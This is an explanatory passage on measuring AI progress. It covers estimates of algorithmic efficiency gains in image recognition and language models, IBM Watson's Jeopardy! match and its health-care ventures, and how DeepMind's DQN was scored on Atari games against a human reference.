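If a developer in 2026 can match a 2024 system with a tenth of the operations, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, measured in 2024 terms. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated that the effective compute used in the largest AI experiments grew 7.5-million-fold from 2012 to 2018. Physical training compute grew 300,000-fold over the same period, which implies a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

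In the formula, better methods and more hardware are interchangeable. But nobody has trained a 2012 system with 7.5 million times its original compute, so nobody knows whether it would have matched the systems of 2018. Hernandez and Brown thought new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they could observe.

### How researchers estimate the gain

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to run an old and a new method until both reach the same score, then compare how many operations each used, as Hippke did with two versions of Stockfish. The old method has to be able to reach that score, so the comparison shows how many fewer operations it now takes to repeat an old achievement. The approach is also expensive for large systems, because they have to be retrained.

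Researchers can instead collect published results for many systems and fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and release date. If newer systems do better than older ones trained with the same compute, they attribute the difference to better methods. This approach covers far more systems, but the estimate depends on how the researchers assume performance varies with compute. Developers also adopted better methods and larger budgets in the same years, so the effects of the two are hard to separate, as they were in the chess ratings.

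### Estimates from 2013 to 2024

In 2013 Katja Grace compared software and hardware gains in six fields, including chess, Go and physics simulation. As Hernandez and Brown report, she found that the gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. She suggested treating this estimate as optimistic, because people are more likely to notice and measure progress on problems where it is fast.

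One of her fields was mixed-integer programming, finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send on each route. Successive releases of commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on the same hardware. The total speedup was several hundred thousand-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold from Moore's law. However, the chief executive of one of the software companies designed the test and analysed the results.

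Algorithmic progress is very uneven. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of more than 100 algorithm families. For problems of moderate size, only 30% to 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware, and many had stagnated.

Hernandez and Brown measured algorithmic progress in image recognition by counting the operations needed to train later networks to the accuracy of AlexNet. AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the wave of interest in neural networks, put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach that accuracy, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's Law, would have given a factor of 11.

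The newest network in the comparison needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass, which together made it 44 times more efficient. But that figure depends on details of the experiment. A small change to the training schedule often raised a network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold. AlexNet had also nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain from 44 to 30.

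Ho and colleagues estimated the gain for language models statistically, using about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a known formula for a model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. The formula means that a model predicts better if it is larger or is trained on more text, with diminishing returns to both. Ho and his co-authors then assumed that better methods multiply the effective values of N and D each by a constant factor every year, and estimated those factors from the data.

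Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two gains multiply. If T_N and T_D are the doubling times for effective parameters and effective data, the doubling time T_C for effective compute is given by

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the model and kept one that predicted held-out results well. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute still improved language models more than better algorithms did.

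This estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho accepts that this assumption is clearly false in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review from Epoch AI. He reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower, and calls this argument potentially devastating for his own paper.

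### Why recent estimates differ by a factor of 20

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They related a model's capability C to its training compute F with the equation

C = k log F + b

The slope k is the gain in capability from extra compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k, 0.168, is the average across three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models that shared a recipe but differed in compute. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

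The estimates range from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction a year, mainly because k is so uncertain. The slope from the Llama 2 models implies about fourfold a year, and the slope from Llama 3.1 implies about 20-fold. If extra compute helps only a little, better recipes must account for more of the observed improvement. Twelve models from one company are a weak basis for estimating that slope.

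MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, gives the highest of these estimates. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Scher distinguishes it from frontier progress, which is how quickly better methods raise the best available capability for a given growth in compute. Catch-up can be faster because developers can train a small model on a larger one's outputs (distillation) and already know that the goal is achievable.

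Scher measured only catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. A weighted average gave 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. After taking other studies into account, his overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

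The individual lines range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less, but the improvements behind that difference took longer than a week to develop. A commenter on Scher's full post argued that Grok 3 and a large Llama model were driving the results. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell to 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The median is therefore the better summary of his data.

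The same commenter also objected that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, which raises their scores more than their usefulness. The commenter added that many newer models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they need less training compute for a given score but more compute per use. Scher and the commenter still made similar forecasts for September 2026. Scher expected the compute needed for one specific score to fall 20-fold in a year, and the commenter expected it to fall about 13-fold.

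Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used a statistical model to estimate algorithmic progress at threefold a year in 2025, with a range of 2- to 40-fold. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho gave a personal best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Unlike most estimates, his is meant to cover post-training.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
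| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability of leading language models | 6× | 4.6 months |
| Ho's review for Epoch AI | All training of language models, personal best guess | 10× | 3.6 months |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 3 months |
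| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 57× | 2 months |

Much of the gap between the threefold and 60-fold annual estimates comes from measuring different things over different years. Including post-training, distillation and the move to longer reasoning raises the estimate. The gap looks smaller in doublings, at 1.6 a year versus 5.9, but it is still far too large for forecasters to ignore. Over five years, threefold annual growth compounds to 243-fold, while 60-fold growth would compound to almost 800 million-fold.

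Agreement between estimates can also be misleading, because different quantities can improve at similar rates without confirming one another. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures for different quantities that all imply halving times of six to eight months: the 2024 estimate for pre-training, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a figure for the price of running openly available models.

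A simple comparison supports the view that algorithmic efficiency improves at least a few-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. According to Ho's review, the difference implies two- to fivefold progress a year. Claims of much faster progress at the frontier need stronger evidence than a few trend lines fitted to noisy data.

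### How much comes from better data

Tenfold progress a year would mean developers became a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with the two models' designs, which are not very different. Better training data is one possible explanation. Developers used to train on largely unprocessed web pages, and now filter them heavily and add text generated by other models for the tasks they care about. If better data explains most of the gain, "algorithmic progress" is a poor name for it.

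Distillation shows how large such gains can be. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the compute needed to copy a capability, but it doesn't show that anyone could have reached the capability first with so little. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid progress, so data may not explain all of it.

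### Taking the innovations back out

The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find out which innovations had produced that gain. They built a small modern language model with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler alternative, and retrained it. They then compared the compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

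| Newer choice | Gain over the alternative |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a method of adjusting parameters that adapts the size of each step | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a way of representing word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | 1.17× |
| A simpler formula for rescaling signals | 1.09× |
| Different schedules for shrinking the steps during training | under 1.05× |

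The combined gain was smaller than these figures suggest. The team built a "retro" model with four components changed back to older versions. Based on the product of the separate gains, the modern model should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Their explanation is that modern components work well together, so a single old component reduces efficiency more in a modern model than it would among other old components.

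They also compared the modern model with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading type of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and carries a summary of what it has read. The transformer, the design behind current language models, can compare all the words in a passage directly. With every tested improvement, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Including other researchers' estimates for innovations they had not tested themselves, such as better data, raised the total to about 76 times, far short of 22,000.

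### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach's team then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

This is because the transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute increases. After subtracting the error that no model can avoid, they found that the transformer's loss was proportional to C^−0.093 and the LSTM's to C^−0.067, where C is training compute. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as C^0.39, so it increases by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

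As compute increased, the retro and modern transformers improved at nearly the same rate. The newer components made the transformer slightly more efficient at every size, but their benefit hardly grew with scale.

The other gain that depended on scale came from dividing compute differently between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on more parameters. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers should increase parameters and training text at the same rate. This makes little difference for small models, but large models trained according to the 2020 recommendation had far too little training text.

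Gundlach's team extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. The total gain was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Because the gains multiply, the team used logarithms to divide the credit. On that basis, the two changes that depend on scale, transformers and the Chinchilla correction, account for 88% of the total.

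At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from better algorithms over a decade might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement from hardware that doubles every two years. Companies with the largest budgets got most of the benefit, and a university laboratory with a few chips got much less.

Measured progress also depends on the baseline. The team considered a series of ever larger models that use mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each word, and assumed that this design doubles training efficiency at every size. As compute grows, the series becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs. It stays exactly twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its progress relative to them is zero. The 63% comes from using an existing invention at a larger scale, so it would continue even if researchers invented nothing more.

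The main weakness of this work is how far it extrapolates. The largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the 2023 compute budget is about five orders of magnitude above that of the largest LSTMs. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might shrink the gap.

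Genewein and colleagues hold that most algorithmic progress comes from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Gundlach's experiments on small models are good evidence against this for the components tested. But the experiments didn't test data, post-training, or the reasoning methods that became important after 2023. Many small improvements in those areas could still add up to a large gain.

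### If spending stops growing

Genewein and colleagues estimate annual growth in effective compute by multiplying the yearly growth in price-performance (1.5-fold), investment (2.5-fold) and algorithmic efficiency (threefold). The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. If investment stopped growing and nothing else changed, effective compute would grow fourfold a year (10/2.5). A thousandfold increase would then take five years instead of three.

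But efficiency might also grow more slowly if investment stayed flat. Dividing the tenfold annual growth in effective compute by the 3.75-fold growth in physical compute leaves an efficiency gain of 2.67-fold a year. If this gain came entirely from using existing methods at larger scale, efficiency would rise as physical compute to the power 0.74, because 3.75^0.74 is about 2.67. With flat investment, physical compute would grow only 1.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.35-fold, so effective compute would only about double each year. The next table also gives the case where scale accounts for half of the doublings in efficiency.

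| Efficiency gain that depends on scale | Effective compute per year, flat investment | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0× | 5.0 years |
| Half | 2.8× | 6.6 years |
| All | 2.0× | 9.8 years |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, since researchers would keep finding new methods. But they need compute for experiments, and flat budgets would limit how many large experiments they could run. Some ideas that look good in small models fail in large ones, and others may help only at large scale. So even the first row could be too optimistic.

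The same uncertainty affects predictions of an intelligence explosion. In the usual models, an explosion occurs if doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency. In his review, Ho notes that these models attribute gains to research effort that may have come from larger training runs, which would make an explosion look more likely than it is. They also tend to assume that efficiency has grown only threefold a year, which makes an explosion look less likely. After the review, Ho thought an explosion was less likely than he had before, but he did not rule it out.

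### How a forecast from hardware alone goes wrong

Better methods keep lowering the computing power needed for human-level AI, so a forecast that treats this requirement as fixed will tend to be too late. Cotra's 2020 forecast allowed for this, but assumed the requirement would halve only every two to three years. Starting from 10³⁵ FLOP, halving every two and a half years lowers the requirement to about 6 × 10³³ FLOP after a decade, while halving every eight months lowers it to about 3 × 10³⁰. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it takes almost five years to grow from the lower figure to the higher one. Cotra chose a low rate partly because progress on benchmarks can overstate general progress, which remains a reasonable concern.

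The forecast can also be too early. In the years when AI improved most, budgets grew and methods improved along with price-performance. A forecaster who compares AI's abilities only with the price of computing will attribute the effects of all three to cheaper chips. On Genewein's figures, effective compute has grown tenfold while price-performance grew 1.5-fold. If budgets level off and efficiency gains shrink with them, the same improvement in chips will come with a much smaller increase in effective compute, and the abilities the forecaster expects will arrive late or not at all.

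## Jeopardy!: what IBM Watson's win showed

In February 2011, IBM's Watson computer system beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful players of the American quiz show Jeopardy!, in a televised match. Chess has exact rules and a small board, but Jeopardy! clues can be about almost anything and often involve wordplay, so many people took the win as a sign that machines were beginning to understand language. The win was good evidence of progress on short factual questions. But Watson took IBM about four years to build, did poorly in medicine, and worked quite differently from the language models that answer such questions today.

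### Why IBM chose a quiz show

A Jeopardy! board has 30 clues in six categories. The host reads a clue aloud, and then a light signals that the three players can press their buzzers. Anyone who presses too early must wait half a second to try again. The first player to buzz answers. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and lets the other players try. Players also bet on a few hidden "Daily Double" clues and on a final clue.

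IBM wanted a public challenge to follow its chess computer Deep Blue, preferably one with business uses. Gianchandani (2011) reports in *Watson's Lead Developer* that an IBM vice president got the idea of using *Jeopardy!* in a restaurant, when the other diners rushed to a television to watch Jennings extend his record of consecutive wins. Companies keep much of their knowledge in ordinary documents, and IBM hoped to sell systems that could find precise answers in them.

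The clues were too varied for Watson to rely on a simple database. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes a sample of 20,000 clues that named 2,500 different types of answer, such as "country" or "maneuver". The 200 most common types covered less than half of the sample. Watson could look up the answer in an existing database for fewer than 2% of clues. Some clues were puzzles. In a rhyming category, for example, the place where Pelé stores his ball is a "soccer locker". IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound and clues that the host has to explain.

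### How Watson answered a clue

IBM called Watson's software DeepQA. Watson had no internet connection during play, so the team gave it encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works beforehand, along with related passages from the web. It handled each clue in six steps:

1. **Clue analysis.** Programs parse the grammar, find the word that names the type of answer, and split some clues into parts.
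2. **Candidate generation.** Several search engines look through the stored text and produce a few hundred possible answers. The right answer was among the top 250 for about 85% of clues.
3. **Filtering.** Quick tests reduce the list to about 100 candidates.
4. **Evidence scoring.** The system searches again for passages that mention each candidate, and more than 50 separate programs score the evidence.
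5. **Ranking.** The system merges different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe". A model trained on questions with known answers then combines the scores into an estimate of the probability that each candidate is right.
6. **Buzzing.** Watson buzzes if its confidence in the best candidate is above a threshold.

Watson's scoring programs evaluated candidate answers in different ways. One clue asked who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, and a stored passage reported that Ford had pardoned Nixon on that date. Programs that compared words gave Ford and Nixon similar scores, but a program that compared who did what to whom scored Nixon higher. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, a program that checked dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and left Cervantes.

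Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014) explain in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* how they decided when Watson should buzz. Its default confidence threshold for buzzing was 50%, which surprised many of the human players it practiced against. At 50% confidence, buzzing gains a player nothing on average, but staying silent gives the opponents a chance to score.

Let G be the increase in a player's chance of winning the game after a right answer, and N the change after staying silent, which is negative. A wrong answer costs about G and also lets the opponents try, so it changes the player's chance by N − G. With confidence c, buzzing is better than silence if

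cG + (1 − c)(N − G) ≥ N, or c ≥ G/(2G − N)

For a human player facing a $1,000 clue early in the game, they estimated G at 3.25 percentage points and N at −0.96, which gives a threshold of 44%. A player should therefore sometimes buzz with an answer that is more likely to be wrong than right. Watson recalculated its threshold near the end of a game, and the threshold could fall to zero when a wrong answer would do no harm.

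### Precision and the share of clues answered

The DeepQA team measured progress by precision at a given share of clues attempted, where precision is the percentage of attempted clues that the system got right. Suppose a system can correctly answer 40 out of 100 clues. If it attempts all of them, its precision is 40%. If it can perfectly identify which of its answers are right and attempts only 50 clues, its precision is 80%. If it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, its precision stays at 40% however few clues it attempts.

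| System or player | Share of clues answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's earlier question-answering system, 2007 | 100% | 13% |
| The same system, most confident answers only | 5% | 47% |
| DeepQA, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| DeepQA, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical Jeopardy! winners | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Jennings during his winning streak | 62% | 92% |

DeepQA improved greatly in three years, but the table makes it look stronger against people than it was. Human winners answered only the clues on which they beat two opponents to the buzzer, while IBM tested DeepQA without opponents. The winners may have known many more answers than they had a chance to give.

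### The match and the buzzer

Watson played 55 practice games against former champions in the autumn of 2010 and won 39 of them. According to Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, Watson beat Jennings and Rutter on 14 January 2011, a month before the broadcast. Over two games, Watson scored 77,147, Jennings 24,000 and Rutter 21,600. Two games are weak evidence of the size of the gap, as Ferrucci and colleagues had warned before the match. The practice games and the precision tests are better evidence.

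Watson received each clue as text when the humans saw it on the screen. In *Humanity Lost on Jeopardy!*, dreeves (2011) called its reaction time on the buzzer an unfair advantage, and a former contestant made a similar complaint in Discover's *Jeopardy Champion*. In an essay quoted in Hot Air's *What it's like to get whipped by a computer on Jeopardy* (2011), Jennings described Watson's buzzing as perfectly timed, but added that buzzer speed also decides most games between people.

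IBM's own estimates suggest that Watson's advantage on the buzzer was large. Tesauro and colleagues put its chance of winning the buzzer at about 70% when two top players were also trying, compared with 33% if all three were equally fast. They also estimated that the ten best players in the show's records tried to answer about 86% of clues and were right on about 92% of those, so they knew the answers to roughly 78% of all clues. In the 2010 tests, Watson got somewhat more than 67% right when it had to answer every clue. Watson improved before the match and the human figures are rough, but Jennings and Rutter may well have known more answers than it did.

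Betting and choosing clues mattered too. In IBM's simulations, better strategy raised Watson's chance of winning from 50% to 70% without improving its answers. The final score therefore exaggerates Watson's lead in knowledge. Still, buzzing quickly helps only a player who already has a reliable answer, and no earlier system could produce one in about three seconds.

### How much came from hardware

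An early version of Watson took two hours to answer one clue on a single processor. The team divided the work among about 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to between three and five seconds. Gianchandani reports that Watson had more than 2,800 cores by the match. They filled ten racks, and slides from IBM (2011) describe the servers as a model already on sale.

The extra cores made Watson fast enough to compete, but they didn't make its answers more accurate. By the end of 2008, DeepQA already reached 70% precision when it took two hours per clue. In the short run, little of the speedup came from Moore's law. If one processor had doubled in speed every two years, a 2,500-fold gain would have taken about 23 years. IBM got it at once by buying more processors and choosing a method that was easy to divide among them.

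Computing power helped more during development. In three years, the team ran over 5,500 experiments, averaging about 2,000 processor-hours each, and used the results to decide which techniques to keep. Together, the experiments would have taken a single processor more than 1,200 years. About 20 researchers and engineers did this work, so the improvement in precision came from both human effort and large-scale testing, and the published results don't separate the two.

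Watson's hardware also offers a test of Moravec's forecast. Powers (2011) gives a speed of up to 33 billion operations per second for each of roughly 2,500 cores, or about 8 × 10¹³ in total. That is close to Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ for the human brain, yet Watson could do little except answer questions.

In 2008 the team also tested DeepQA on more simply worded questions from a government-sponsored research competition. It got about 35% right without changes and over 60% after a few weeks of adaptation. Two systems designed for that competition got less than 50%. This is good evidence that the design could transfer to similar questions, although it needed new components and new training.

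### Claims about understanding

Gaidos, in *Watson a game-changer for science*, wrote that the computer had to "understand" to win. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* reported that AI experts considered the win even more extraordinary than Deep Blue's. The DeepQA team had been more careful, writing in 2010 that the challenge did not cover every aspect of question answering.

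Watson's mistakes are a reason to be careful about saying that it "understood" the clues. The final clue of one game, in the category "U.S. Cities", described a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Watson answered Toronto. It had learned from past games that category titles were often unreliable, so it gave the title little weight. Strictly requiring answers to match the title might have prevented this mistake but would have caused others. For example, when the team required answers about months to be one of the usual twelve, Watson missed a clue about Ramadan.

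A person would see that "U.S. Cities" has to be taken literally and that a question about a Muslim month does not call for January or June. Watson had no general way to make such distinctions. Its answer was absurd, but its confidence estimate worked well, giving Toronto only 14% and Chicago, the right answer, 11%. Watson would have stayed silent on an ordinary clue, but the final clue requires an answer.

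### Watson in health care

IBM then tried to sell Watson to hospitals. Vuori (2023), in a business-school case study, recounts that senior managers and the media claimed it would soon be better at diagnosis than the sharpest doctors. The record was much weaker:

- By February 2017, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had dropped a project for recommending cancer treatments after spending $62 million, according to Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health’s stumble and possible fall*.
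- In June 2017, Darrow (2017), in *Has IBM Watson’s AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?*, found it unclear whether Watson had brought IBM any profit or much new business.
- Later that year, Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reported that Watson for Oncology based its recommendations entirely on training by human experts, not on its own insights from patient data. IBM replied that the product was in its infancy and saved doctors time.
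- By 2018, more than a dozen partners and customers had stopped or reduced their cancer projects, according to MM+M, a trade magazine. IBM's health division was bringing in nearly $1 billion in revenue but losing money.
- In 2022, IBM sold the division's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

Commercial failure is only indirect evidence about the technology. IBM used the Watson name for many products and spent about $4 billion on health-data companies that, by Telecare Aware's account, it didn't know how to use. But medicine also lacks much of what made Jeopardy! manageable. A clue has one short answer that everyone accepts, and the team could train and test Watson on thousands of old clues. Nobody has a similar archive showing which treatment would have been best for each past patient, because doctors see only the result of the treatment they chose.

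### Factual questions since Watson

Language models can now discuss an answer, explain it and handle questions in many formats, but they often guess when uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to benchmarks that give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only help. The paper proposes deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. At t = 50%, a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, as in Jeopardy! scoring.

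OpenAI's summary of that paper compares two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for language models. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. Under Jeopardy! scoring, with each clue worth one point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

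*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, also deducts a point for each wrong answer. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 53% of its questions right, but it answered 88% of the rest incorrectly instead of declining. The scores show that knowing more answers doesn't necessarily make a system better at recognizing which ones it doesn't know. They don't mean Watson was more accurate, because these questions are much harder for language models than typical quiz clues.

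The match tested Watson's speed, betting and ability to find short answers and judge their reliability. Its win was a poor guide to the method that later succeeded. IBM's team combined more than 100 techniques for analyzing language and evidence, while a language model learns to handle these tasks within one neural network, mostly by predicting text. In 2010 the DeepQA team reported that progress was slowing because the remaining problems were either very hard or very specialized. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected years of work on each new kind of question, but AlexNet drew attention to neural networks only a year after the match.

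## Atari games: how learning programs are scored against people

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a DeepMind program that learned seven Atari video games from only the screen image and the score. IBM had built Deep Blue for chess and Watson for Jeopardy!, and neither could play the other's game. DeepMind used the same learning method for every Atari game and gave it no knowledge about any of them. By 2020 a successor had outscored a human reference player on all 57 games of the standard set. This is good evidence that one method can learn many games, but the reference player scored far below the best people, and the program practised each game separately for the equivalent of decades.

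### The Arcade Learning Environment

The Atari 2600 is a home console from 1977 with more than 500 games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned these games into a test for AI. Its software runs each game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. At each step the AI program, or agent, receives the screen image and picks one of 18 actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button. The agent's reward is the change in the game's score. The console shows 60 frames per second, but the emulator can run up to 6,000, so an agent can practise much faster than a person.

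Bellemare and colleagues wanted to measure general competence, so they looked for tasks that were varied, resembled situations an agent might face in practice, and came from people with no stake in the result. Atari games suited this purpose because commercial programmers had written them to entertain people. The researchers also proposed a safeguard against methods that work only on familiar games, and followed it themselves by adjusting their programs on five games and then testing them on 50 others. One program, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the first five and much worse on the rest.

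The learning programs of 2012 used features that people had designed, such as whether a colour appeared in some part of the screen. They beat simple strategies, such as acting at random or always pressing the same button, on 40 of 55 games. In Tennis, the best strategy they found was not to play, which avoided losing points.

The team also tried the approach that had worked in chess, letting a program test moves in the emulator before choosing one. With 18 actions per frame, one second of play allows about 10⁷⁵ sequences, so the better of two search methods explored only the promising ones. It scored 290,700 in Asterix, while the best learning program scored 987. At least one of the two methods beat every learning program and simple strategy on 49 of the 55 games. But choosing each action took about 15 seconds, 180 times too slow for real-time play. The search also needed a perfect copy of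 the game that it could rewind, which human players don't have.

### How DQN learns

DeepMind's program, a deep Q-network (DQN), uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of examples of correct answers. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, usually 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

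Correct values have to satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available there. An agent that knew the correct values could play perfectly by always choosing the action with the highest Q. DQN starts with a neural network whose estimates are random, and improves them by repeating five steps:

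1. **Look.** The program shrinks the screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels and gives the network the last four frames, so that movement is visible.
2. **Act.** The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value. Otherwise it acts at random, always at first and 10% of the time after a million frames.
3. **Remember.** It stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in a memory that covers the latest million frames.
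4. **Replay.** It draws 32 stored experiences at random and calculates a target for each, y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′).
5. **Adjust.** It changes the network's parameters slightly to reduce the squared difference between y and its estimate Q(s, a).

Suppose hitting a brick in Breakout earns a reward of 1, and the network's estimate for the best action in the next situation is 5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the network's estimate for the hit was 5.5, training moves it up towards 5.95. Over many repetitions, the value of a reward spreads back to the earlier moves that led to it.

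Replaying memories solves a problem with learning from play as it happens. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and the agent's own choices determine what it sees next. If it comes to prefer moving left, it will mostly practise on the left side of the screen, and its estimates can get stuck or grow without limit. Random samples from a long memory mix old and new behaviour, and the agent can learn from each experience several times.

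Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and settings for all seven games. Their only change to the games was to count every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1 during training, because some games award points in ones and others in thousands. This meant that training didn't distinguish large gains from small ones. The agent still beat every earlier learning method on six of the games and a human expert on three.

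In the early 1990s, a program called TD-Gammon reached the level of the best human backgammon players by learning from its own games. Similar attempts at chess and Go did worse, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. The 2013 paper tested whether 20 years of better hardware, together with newer kinds of neural networks, could extend TD-Gammon's success. The results suggest they could, but don't show how much the hardware contributed.

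DeepMind's 2015 paper in Nature extended the test to 49 games. This version of the agent calculated its targets with an older copy of the network, updated every 10,000 steps, which made learning more stable. The agent played 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of non-stop play. Training took about a week on a single GPU, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015).

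### Human-normalised scores

A score of 400 is superb in Breakout and terrible in Ms. Pac-Man, so researchers convert raw scores to a common scale:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play scores 0% and the human reference player scores 100%. In the 2015 paper, the reference player was a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. For Breakout the formula gives 100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or 1,327%. The next table shows this and other results from the 2015 paper, as van Hasselt and colleagues reprint them.

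| Game | Random play | Human reference | DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,708% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Tennis | −23.8 | −8.9 | −2.5 | 143% |
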